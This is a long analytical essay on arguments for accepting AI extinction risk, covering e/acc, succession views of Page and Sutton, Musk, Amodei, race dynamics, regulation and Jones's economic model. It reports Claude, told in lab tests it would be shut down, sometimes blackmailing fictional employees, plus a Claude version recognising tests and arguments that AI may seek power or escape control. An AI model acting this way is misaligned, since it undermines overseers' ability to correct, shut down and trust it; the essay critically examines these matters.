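
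That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive the movement's aims from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They began with the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter rearranges itself to draw more energy from its surroundings. On their account, living things replicate because more copies use more energy, and intelligence emerged because it helps life find resources. They regarded capitalism as a form of intelligence at the scale of a civilization. They concluded that the universe favours ever larger and smarter civilizations, and that people should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. They wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Jezos said he believed intelligence would have to leave biological bodies behind to reach the stars.

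A reader replied beneath the post with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but instead explains that the universe wills her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. Even if he is right about the ecology, he is a monstrous doctor, because a description of what nature does is not a reason to help it along. The physics also gives no reason to promote civilization in particular, since a wildfire turns a forest's stored energy into heat far faster than the living trees did.

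Inevitability does not support the argument either. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of "technocapitalism" cannot be stopped. If this were literally true, a movement to accelerate it would be pointless. If people can speed it up, they can presumably also slow it down or steer it, so they need a reason to choose one of these over the others.

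Jezos and bayeslord also had an argument that doesn't depend on the cosmology. They cited a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. By this reasoning, a society in which people can try many things should adapt better than one run from the top, where regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system. This is a respectable case for markets, where selection works because failed companies die while their rivals carry on. It doesn't extend to a failure that kills everyone, because selection needs survivors.

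The notes give no probability of extinction. They say there is no need to worry about "zombie" AI, meaning intelligence without consciousness, because conscious minds should outcompete it. They offer no evidence for this. If it is wrong, unconscious machines could fill the universe, leaving nobody to enjoy the progress. Even if the machines were conscious, valuing digital and human minds equally would not commit anyone to accepting mass killing, because it gives equal reason to object to killing either.

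### Page's reported remark and Sutton's case for succession

Larry Page's views on succession are known mostly from what other people say he told them. Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015 and told the jury that OpenAI exists because of it. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk also testified that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived.

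Musk was a party to the case and had reason to make the story vivid, and the accounts differ on details. Walter Isaacson's biography sets the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, while the report quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) sets it at his 44th birthday in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark also described Page's argument in his book *Life 3.0*, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes from a Wall Street Journal essay. According to Tegmark, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought it wrong to restrain it. Lovely, citing several independent sources, reports that Page privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". It is therefore fairly safe to believe that Page argued for succession. But Musk is the only source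 for the line about extinction being fine, and Page could have welcomed digital minds while expecting people to live happily beside them.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, in March 2025. That September he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, and gave four reasons. He argued that no government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

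The successors Sutton envisioned might be augmented humans rather than machines, so he was not predicting extinction. The first step of his argument is weaker than it looks, because countries can agree to forbid one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in 1963, but they still gave up testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If governments could do something similar with superintelligence, succession might come much later, or on terms that people had chosen.

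Taking "the point of view of the universe", Sutton described a history in which dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. He thought people should be proud of this. But he also told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or to be horrified by them. If people do have that choice, the history of the universe doesn't determine which response is right, and they need some way to tell a good succession from a bad one.

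Patel accepted all four steps but was not reassured. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He also argued that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. He suggested treating AI as a good parent treats a child, with some care about its values but without planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, though he agreed that any change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because a voluntary succession would require some way for people to refuse it, and Sutton had observed earlier in the conversation that most people have little influence on what happens.

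The Wall Street Journal's essayist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. In the passages that Slashdot reproduces, Sutton answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that most species go extinct eventually. If people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". He thus accepted replacement on a condition that nobody could check beforehand. He also compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn theirs off. Most parents accept that their children will outlive them, but that is very different from accepting that their children will kill them.

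The essayist thought this thinking amounted to "might makes right". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told him that few people hold such beliefs but that they occupy "stations of great influence". Sutton has not changed his position. In *The future of AI*, a February talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urged people to embrace it with courage and pride. He is also building AI at Oak Lab, which he co-founded. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the pair's goal as a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

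### Barnett and the price of waiting

Matthew Barnett is a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all paid work with AI. He thinks extinction by AI is very unlikely but possible, and says it would be an absolute disaster for everyone alive. He still favours acceleration because he expects AI to bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of people who would otherwise die or stay poor while they waited.

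Barnett's support for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. If safe AI ended death from age and disease as soon as it arrived, a pause would have to lower the risk by more than about three-quarters of a point per year to save more lives than were lost to the delay. That is roughly the share of living people who die each year. Barnett's examples are well above and well below that threshold, at ten points and a tenth of a point per year.

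Barnett believes a real pause would not be worth it. He argues that planes, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and that language models have already become more reliable in the same way. He sees no evidence that the models are only pretending to behave well. But even if today's models are sincere, methods that work on systems people can check may fail on systems too capable for them to check. If a few years of research on that problem could cut the risk from 10% to 5%, they would be worth it by Barnett's own standard.

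Other people take the impersonal view and object that Barnett leaves out the generations that extinction would prevent. He mainly answers that AIs capable of killing humanity would probably build their own civilization. An asteroid could leave the universe empty, but AIs would still occupy it, so on his view the lives specifically at stake are those of the eight billion people alive now. Barnett is not a successionist, since he would regard their deaths as terrible, but his argument depends on the successionists' premise that digital lives could matter as much as human ones.

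Barnett replies to doubts about this by saying that an AI civilization might be worth far more or far less than a human one, and that nobody knows which. That uncertainty is not a reason to leave the future out of the calculation. If an AI civilization is equally likely to be as good as a human one or worthless, human extinction still halves the expected value of the future. If the better case is instead twice as good as a human civilization, the expected loss is zero. Barnett is right that such guesses are a weak basis for policy, but leaving the future out amounts to guessing that the possible gains and losses cancel exactly.

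A more practical objection is that speeding up medical AI while holding back general-purpose systems could give people the cures without the danger. Fortune's reviewer had roughly this in mind in asking who wanted to slow AI in medicine. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reject the idea in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, arguing that the main obstacle is an economy too small to support transformative medicine, rather than a lack of medical research. Barnett gives the example of MRI scanners, which no amount of extra medical research in 1925 would have put in every hospital, because they depend on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He concludes that the same qualities that would make general-purpose agents the most helpful also give people reason to fear them.

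If he and his colleagues are right, a pause on general AI would delay cures, and Andreessen was not attacking a straw man. But their argument also implies that the cures are further off, because AI would first have to enlarge the economy, which would then have to build the laboratories, factories and hospitals. If this took twenty years, many of the oldest people alive today would die before the cures came, with or without a pause. They would share the risk of extinction from the start and get some extra wealth in return. Mechanize's founders stand to profit from general automation, which is a reason to check their claims about bottlenecks, though not to dismiss them. In 2026, Nick Bostrom formalized the trade-off between risk and longer lives.

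### Khosla's comparison with China

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, weighs the risk of extinction against a political danger rather than a medical one. He has argued that losing the AI race to China is a far greater worry than a sentient AI that kills everyone. This comparison allows for accepting some risk of extinction to avoid losing the race. Andreessen had already called Chinese dominance in AI "the single greatest risk", but he did not think AI could turn on its makers, so he saw no such risk to weigh against it.

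Whether the United States should race China to build AI depends on how much racing would change the risks of Chinese dominance and of extinction, not just on how large those risks are. Suppose an all-out American effort lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 30 percentage points, and life under that dominance would be worth half as much as life without it. Racing then gains 15% of the value of the future, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 15 points to the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks life under Chinese dominance would keep 90% of its value should tolerate only about three extra points. Most people who argue for racing never say how much value they think Chinese dominance would destroy. An AI that escaped human control in Beijing would be no safer for Americans than one that escaped in San Francisco, yet they also tend to leave out the option of an agreement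 with China, which could lower both risks.

### Buterin's selective acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay in November 2023. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually costs lives. He made an exception for superintelligence, because it could produce minds more capable than ours and leave no survivors if it went wrong. He proposed "d/acc" in place of e/acc, with the d standing mainly for "defensive".

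He proposed speeding up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Vaccines and cleaner indoor air would help against engineered pandemics, secure software against hackers, and better ways of checking online claims against propaganda. Many people on both sides of the argument could support this programme because it wouldn't require anyone to give up medicine or growth. It also avoids Andreessen's assumption that anyone who wants to slow one technology must oppose all of them.

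Barnett's point about general-purpose systems is a problem here too. An AI that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so it is not obvious which side gains from speeding it up. Air filters also will not restrain a superintelligence that can outthink its builders. In January 2025, Buterin added two proposals that partly filled this gap. One was to make people legally liable for harm done with AI. The other, which he would use only if liability proved too weak, was a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

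## 2024 to early 2026: executives defend going on

### Musk's case that the good outweighs the bad

Buterin wanted to speed up defensive technologies and hold back superintelligence, which Elon Musk was by then trying to build. Musk had signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. In March 2024 he told the Abundance Summit, a conference for entrepreneurs, that with AI there was "some chance that it will end humanity", which he put at 10 to 20%. He still favoured going on, saying "I think that the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario", according to Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity*.

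Few people who build AI have made this trade so explicitly in public, and Musk continued to make it. At the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June 2024, he said he broadly agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that there was a 10–20% probability of "something terrible happening". When the interviewer asked what this meant, Musk suggested "annihilation or whatever", then added that "the glass is 80 percent full", the news site Nordot reported. In October he told an investment summit in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great". By then xAI had raised $6 billion and was reportedly in talks for a new round that would value it at about $40 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, less than two weeks after xAI launched its Grok 3 chatbot, Musk said there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation".

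Musk credited the range to Hinton, who calls such figures wild guesses, and repeating it does not make it better founded. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy thought Musk's range "too conservative". He put the probability at 99.999999% and said the only way to avoid the outcome was not to build the technology. By the break-even rule, AI would then have to make the future a hundred million times better to be worth building, compared with 1.25 times better at Musk's 20%. Someone who expects robots to do all the work might well believe that AI will improve the future by that smaller amount.

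But it isn't clear that Musk was making this calculation. "Outweighs" could mean that the good outcome is valuable enough to make up for the risk, or only that it is more likely than the bad one. His remark about the glass suggests the second, but a good outcome can be the more likely one and still not justify the risk. For example, an 80% chance of a slightly better future is not worth a 20% chance of extinction. The image is also misleading, because someone handed a glass that is 80% full can drink most of it, whereas people facing a 20% chance of extinction will get either all of the good future or none of it.

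Even read generously, Musk's claim shows only that building AI is better than never building it, but the letter he had signed asked for a delay. Suppose that waiting would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Going ahead now keeps an expected 80% of the good future's value, and waiting keeps an expected 90% of whatever value remains after the delay. Since 0.8 ÷ 0.9 is about 0.89, going ahead now is better only if the delay would lose more than 11% of the good future's value. If the loss is that people now alive die before safe AI arrives, at roughly 0.75% of them a year, the delay would have to last about fifteen years to lose that much. If future generations count too, hardly any delay would be long enough. Since the size of the benefits cancels out, Musk would need to argue that waiting would make AI hardly any safer, or that nobody could arrange the wait.

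### "Alive to see it happen"

Musk's other argument does not depend on AI's benefits. At Cannes he asked himself whether he would want to be around to see it if AI was going to annihilate everyone. He answered "Probably, yes", and called this "fatalism". In July 2025, while presenting xAI's Grok 4 model, he said he expected AI to be good for humanity but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

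Musk's preference is harmless, and perhaps even brave, as a way of living with something one cannot prevent. An astronomer who learned that a comet was about to hit the Earth might be glad of a clear night to watch it. But she would have no reason to steer the comet towards us, and her neighbours, who may not share her interest, would have no reason to let her. Musk was expressing his own curiosity in saying he would rather see the end than miss it, which doesn't mean he prefers annihilation to survival.

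Fatalism is also an odd attitude for Musk, who decides how fast a leading AI company works. The day before the Grok 4 event, Grok had posted attacks on Jews on X, Musk's social network, and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, wrote that Musk had put speed before safety to catch up with Sam Altman. The posts were evidence of how well xAI could control a system it was about to replace with a more capable one, though they were far from an extinction threat. Musk called the speed of AI's progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

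### Pichai's slip and Amodei's 25%

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, discussed p(doom) with the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025. Axios and PPC Land (2025) both quoted him as conceding that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he calls himself optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Taken literally, he was denying that the risk is high. Axios replaced the awkward words with an ellipsis. The press probably understood what he meant, because he went straight on to say that he had faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment", which makes more sense if he intended to say "that doesn't mean I don't think". Still, the remark is a slip of the tongue and gives no number, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks the risk is.

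Pichai was clearer about why he was optimistic. He said the risk had a "self-modulating aspect": if p(doom) became high, all of humanity would want to lower it and would make more progress on doing so. Governments did act this way in the 1980s, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. But they could measure that damage while there was still time to act, and industry could find substitutes. Superintelligence might give no such warning, or people might see the danger and fail to agree on what to do. By mid-2025 Musk and Dario Amodei had for some time put the risk at up to 20% and 25% respectively, yet investors had given their companies more money. Pichai's reassurance could also weaken the response he was counting on, because people who trust others to deal with a danger have less reason to act themselves.

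Amodei gave his best-known figure on 17 September 2025, at an Axios conference in Washington, when Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei asked for his p(doom). Amodei said, "I really hate that term," but Axios reports that he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". Like his range from 2023, the 25% covered more than extinction. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so they are better read as a rough statement of how worried he was than as a calculation.

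When a Bloomberg interviewer remarked in June 2026 that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing, Amodei agreed. "25% is too high," he said, adding that the goal was to make it much lower, in the exchange quoted by The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*. He did not say that the 75% made up for the 25%. Musk thinks the odds are good enough to go ahead. Amodei, whose estimate of the risk is higher, thinks they are not, but he is still developing AI.

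Amodei's urgency comes partly from the death of his father in 2006, from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later, according to Fortune (2025). For patients like his father, a short delay can be fatal. A four-year delay to AI would mean the deaths of about 3% of the people now living. If those deaths were the only drawback, the delay would be worth it as long as it cut a 25% risk of losing everyone to less than about 22.7%. His father's death is a good reason to oppose a long pause that brings little safety, but not a short one that lowers the risk by a few percentage points. Amodei answers that nobody can bring about such a pause.

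### Why the executives say they cannot stop

In 2025 executives were relying more heavily on the race argument. That July the comedian Theo Von asked Altman whether people should slow AI down. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, Altman replied that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and control over AI could slip away from the people who thought most about its effects on society. Altman was assuming that OpenAI is one of the more thoughtful developers. His argument fails without that assumption, because if an equally careful developer took OpenAI's place, OpenAI could leave without making anyone less safe.

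In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Amodei argues that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that no single company can stop others from using it, since it takes little more than data and computing power. If one company abstained, others would build the technology "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, whether by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he cannot see how anyone could persuade or force them to stop. He concludes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable".

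Amodei acknowledges that AI could be dangerous. He describes laboratory tests in which researchers told Claude, Anthropic's own model, that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the off switch. But he thinks the odds are good if people act carefully, and he proposes a "slight moderation" of the pace. Under his plan, democracies would deny China advanced chips and the machines for making them, which would hold back its AI for a few years. They could then use the lead to build AI more carefully, under laws that applied to all their own companies. He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even this plan because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, a problem he calls "the trap."

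Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has heard much the same in private. He accuses governments of letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but he describes the executives rather sympathetically. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he quotes an unnamed chief executive who called the situation an arms race and said "any one of us can't pull out". This executive thought that only government could end the race, and that it would not act without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In February 2026 Russell told NDTV (*"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*) that one of the chief executives regarded such a disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

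Russell told Agence France-Presse the same month that he believed each of the leading chief executives "wants to disarm" but could not do so alone, because investors would fire him (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). This combines two reasons for carrying on: a chief executive who stopped would lose his job, and the company would replace him and continue, so his sacrifice would achieve nothing. Losing his job would be bad for him but gives no one else a reason to accept the risk, so only the second reason is a moral defence. That defence is weaker for people with real power over their companies, such as Musk, whose investors could not easily dismiss him.

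Most of Russell's evidence is second-hand and anonymous, and executives have an obvious interest in telling a worried professor that they would stop if they could. But in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell names two who have said it publicly. According to him, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop if everyone else agreed to. If so, neither accepts the risk for the sake of the benefits, since both would stop if the race could be called off. Amodei's own words are more ambivalent. In the interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said, "I'm not someone who believes we should shut this technology down." He may be willing to join a general pause while opposing a permanent ban, but only a precise commitment would settle what he would agree to.

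The executives say that only a government can stop them, but Vice President JD Vance has used the race argument to explain why the US government may be unable to. Asked in 2025 whether the United States could step in to halt a dangerous AI, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well and Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

### How a company could lower a 25% risk

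Someone can consistently put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and still build AI, though critics often find this absurd. Suppose someone will certainly build superintelligence, and the risk depends on who gets there first. A careful company would run a 15% risk of catastrophe and its rivals a 30% risk. The careful company has a one-in-three chance of being first, so the total risk is one third of 15% plus two thirds of 30%, which is 25%. If the company closed down, the total would be 30%, so its chief executive could believe that his work is saving an expected 400 million lives.

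The result depends on his rivals rushing just as much without him. If they would take more time over safety after he left, the result could change.

| | Rivals' risk if they are first | Careful company's chance of being first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company competes | 30% | one in three | 25% |
| It leaves, and rivals carry on as before | 30% | none | 30% |
| It leaves, and rivals slow down | 22% | none | 22% |

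In this example, the company does more harm than good if its presence raises its rivals' risk by more than five percentage points. According to the summary of the 2026 interview, Amodei claims that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it. He thus recognizes both effects, but he has not published an estimate of the risk without Anthropic, which anyone would need to check his claim.

In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, he compared his position to founding a safer airline, saying that an airline could be ten times safer than all the others and still be unable to guarantee that it would never crash. That is true, but a plane crash doesn't kill the people on other planes, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everybody, whichever company built it.

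Suppose instead that four airlines each have a 7% chance of a crash, and that any crash kills the whole world. The total risk is about 25%. Adding a fifth airline with a tenth of each competitor's risk would raise the total to nearly 26%. To reduce the total, the fifth airline would have to take flights from its competitors or make their planes safer. If its example led each competitor to cut its risk by a tenth, the total would fall to about 23.5%.

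Amodei thinks that Anthropic does have this effect on its competitors, which he calls a "race to the top". He reports that other companies have adopted parts of its method for training a model on a written set of principles. Some have also installed filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic and Google DeepMind exchange safety ideas, and he says DeepMind took up research on how models work internally after Anthropic did. But these measures require a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. The filters account for nearly 5% of the computing cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and Amodei already worries that competitors will remove theirs to save money. If companies might not keep paying 5%, it is hard to believe that Anthropic's example would persuade them to wait a year.

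### Who made the race, and who could end it

The founders of leading AI companies have repeatedly entered the race because they distrusted whoever was ahead. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly to avoid leaving AI to Google. Amodei left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders, then founded Anthropic. Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Each could say that others would build the technology anyway, and each new company made that more true for the next founder. Amodei told Bloomberg that part of the danger comes from new companies that appear "if the void isn't filled". But Anthropic had no void to fill in 2021, because OpenAI and DeepMind were already developing the technology.

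The argument is also harder for a leading company to make, because it can't as plausibly say that others set the pace when they are trying to catch it. In June 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality". Even if rivals would get there "nearly as fast" without Anthropic, the difference could matter. By the test used above, a six-month delay is worth having if it lowers a 25% risk by as little as 0.3 percentage points.

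Amodei replies that a company in the lead can choose to be careful. His example is Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations. He says this cost the company a great deal of business, and that a company further behind could hardly have done it. The restraint was real but short, since in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Amodei also said that Mythos had greatly sped up Anthropic's own research in the meantime, so withholding it from customers did not mean slowing work on its successors.

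Every laboratory has a theory of why AI is safer in its own hands. Altman says the people building it first should be the ones most mindful of society. Amodei says Claude learns good character from its written principles. Musk said at Cannes that the most important thing was to train AI to be truthful and curious. But the companies cannot all be safer than their competitors. If three companies each believe that their own risk is 15% and that each of the other two has a risk of 30%, at most one can be right, and an outsider who cannot tell which should discount all three claims. Amodei more or less accepts this, at least for people who know nothing about him. He told Bloomberg that it is "pretty rational" for them to start out distrusting his company.

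If the race forces good people to do dangerous things, they should want someone to end it. Russell calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both are tempted to break any agreement. But someone who would gladly stop if everyone else did is not in that position. He only needs to be sure that the others have stopped, because winning the race is worth nothing to him if the AI he builds kills him. An agreement with good inspections might then hold without heavy punishments. However, anyone who believes that his own AI would be safe would still be tempted to cheat, and, as just described, the executives all believe something like this.

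Amodei objects that nobody could enforce a general halt on China. Yet he sees some chance of global restraint on biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Dictators presumably don't want to lose control to a machine either. He is right that an AI treaty would be hard to verify, since inspectors would have to find out what goes on inside Chinese data centres. But his own plan relies on advanced chips being difficult to make and coming from few suppliers, which would also help inspectors count them. His plan also gives the democracies a lead of a few years, during which they could slow down without falling behind. By his own account, then, a substantial slowdown would be possible for a while if governments adopted his measures.

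When Bloomberg's interviewer asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer, Amodei said he identified more with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. The comparison is less comforting than he may have meant. Szilard helped draft the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the American project continued. In 1945 Szilard petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Fear of a rival is better founded today, because China is much closer behind in AI than Germany was on the bomb. But once people have built laboratories, secured budgets and formed ambitions around a race, it can continue even after the original reason for it has gone.

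### Häggström's reading of Amodei's essay

Olle Häggström had already complained that nobody consulted the people whose lives were at stake. In *Full speed ahead!*, he commends Amodei for speaking so openly about the danger as the head of Anthropic, but attacks most of the conclusions Amodei draws from it. He thinks Amodei's essay caricatures "doomers" as people who use the language of religion and science fiction. He asks how anyone could discuss a plan to build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's own phrase, without sounding like a science fiction fan. The criticism is fair, although Amodei does say that many people have thought about the risks soberly for years.

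The more important dispute is over how likely AI is to seek power. According to a long-standing argument, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a capable enough AI will try to take it from humans. Amodei says people mistake this vague conceptual argument for proof, and writes that those who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat stories turn out wrong. Häggström regards this as an appeal to authority, and says that if Amodei has learned from laboratory work that the argument fails, he should explain how.

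As part of his explanation, Amodei says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically complicated, with a range of humanlike personalities picked up from their training text, rather than focused on a single goal. But the models they studied are weaker than people, and he writes that hidden flaws seem especially likely to appear as AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it will then have many more ways to act and to deceive. He also admits that one version of Claude could tell when researchers were testing it. His evidence is a reason to doubt that disaster is inevitable, and he claims little more than that, but it does not show that the danger is small enough to accept.

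Häggström criticizes Amodei's final paragraph most harshly. In it, Amodei writes that humanity can "win" and that "we have no time to lose". Häggström sees in this a man who thinks of himself as a superhero and might launch superintelligence without asking the rest of us. That reads a lot into a rousing ending. Amodei later told Bloomberg that larger-than-life figures will not get humanity through this, and that it needs "checks and balances everywhere". The checks his company has supported are a better test of whether he means it.

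### What the companies did about regulation

AI companies and their leaders have both supported and opposed regulation. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Musk said the state should probably pass it, even though it would have covered his own competing company. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

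Anthropic later supported two laws that passed, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, which require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Neither law limits how much risk a company may take. Amodei argues that regulation coerces people who doubt the danger and may be right, and that clumsy rules provoke a backlash, so he wants to start with modest rules and strengthen them only if stronger evidence appears. That is reasonable for an uncertain danger of ordinary size, but someone who believes in a 25% chance of things going really badly already has grounds for asking for more than transparency. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year, and they did not wait for repeated meltdowns before setting limits.

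By June 2026, after seeing what Mythos could do, Amodei had gone further and told Bloomberg that the government should require companies to have their models tested and audited before release. Such a rule would also bind his rivals, so the race among American companies is no reason to oppose it. But testing before release may be too late to prevent the danger he fears most, because an AI able to escape human control could do so while still inside the company that built it.

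## 2023 to 2025: economists calculate how much extinction risk is worth taking

Elon Musk gave no calculation when he said in March 2024 that AI's good outcome outweighs the bad one. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, had attempted one a few months earlier. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) asks what chance of killing everyone would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones called this the Oppenheimer question. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere but calculated that the chance was really small, and Jones wanted to know "how small is really small".

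He wanted to find out which assumptions determine whether anyone should shut AI down, and he found that a few of them matter enormously. He did not expect to settle the question itself.

### When to switch off a dangerous machine

Jones begins with a model in which people choose only how many years, T, to run an AI. Each year of use raises consumption, meaning what people spend on living, at a rate g, and kills everyone with probability δ (delta). After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level, and the chance that anyone is alive is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors keep their new standard of living permanently.

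One more year of use adds a fraction g to everyone's consumption and brings a chance δ of losing everything. To weigh these against each other, Jones needs a price for a year of life. He takes the life of a 40-year-old American to be worth about $10 million, in line with the figures that US regulators use. Spread over forty remaining years, that comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes. If v stands for this ratio, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, and people should switch the AI off when

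v = g / δ.

The ratio v rises as people grow richer, because their lives get better while each extra dollar benefits them less. So they eventually stop using the machine, even though it is no more dangerous than when they started.

Jones sets g at 10%, five times the rate at which American incomes have grown over the past 150 years, and δ at 1%, a figure he admits is made up. People should then use AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on utility, which measures how good a given level of consumption makes life. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, which in Jones's version is about 12% of what a year of American life is worth today. The ratio v is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year this takes 40 years. The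 chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so people with this utility function should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

If δ is 2% instead, g / δ is only 5. Since v is already 6, they should never switch the AI on. They should use it only if the risk is below about 1.67% a year (10% ÷ 6), so an error of less than one percentage point in the estimate could change the answer from forty years of use to none, and nobody can estimate the danger of superintelligence that precisely.

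### Why γ matters so much

Economists measure how quickly extra income loses its value with a number called γ (gamma). Logarithmic utility is the case where γ is 1. If γ is 2, each doubling of income adds half as much utility as the doubling before it, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. The difference looks minor in everyday gambles. Someone with a γ of 1 would settle for a guaranteed income of $71,000 instead of a coin toss between $50,000 and $100,000. With a γ of 2 they would settle for $67,000, and with a γ of 3 for $63,000.

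The same three people choose differently when extinction is at stake. If the risk is 1% a year, the person with a γ of 2 would run Jones's AI for four and a half years instead of forty, accepting a total risk of 4% to become 57% richer. The person with a γ of 3 would stop after less than two and a half years.

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. When γ is 2, Jones's formula for the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year now is worth 6 (7 − 1), and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7, so wealth can improve life by at most a sixth. Under the break-even rule, that gain would justify a risk of at most about 14% (1 − 6/7), even if the economy would never grow again without AI.

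In Jones's second model, the economy grows at the usual 2% a year without AI. One person in a hundred dies each year, so life expectancy is 100 years, and after allowing for births, each year counts for 1% less than the one before. AI poses a one-time risk of extinction on the day people adopt it. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adopting AI is still better than never having it. This threshold is Aaronson's Faust parameter, with wealth and health as the benefits instead of knowledge.

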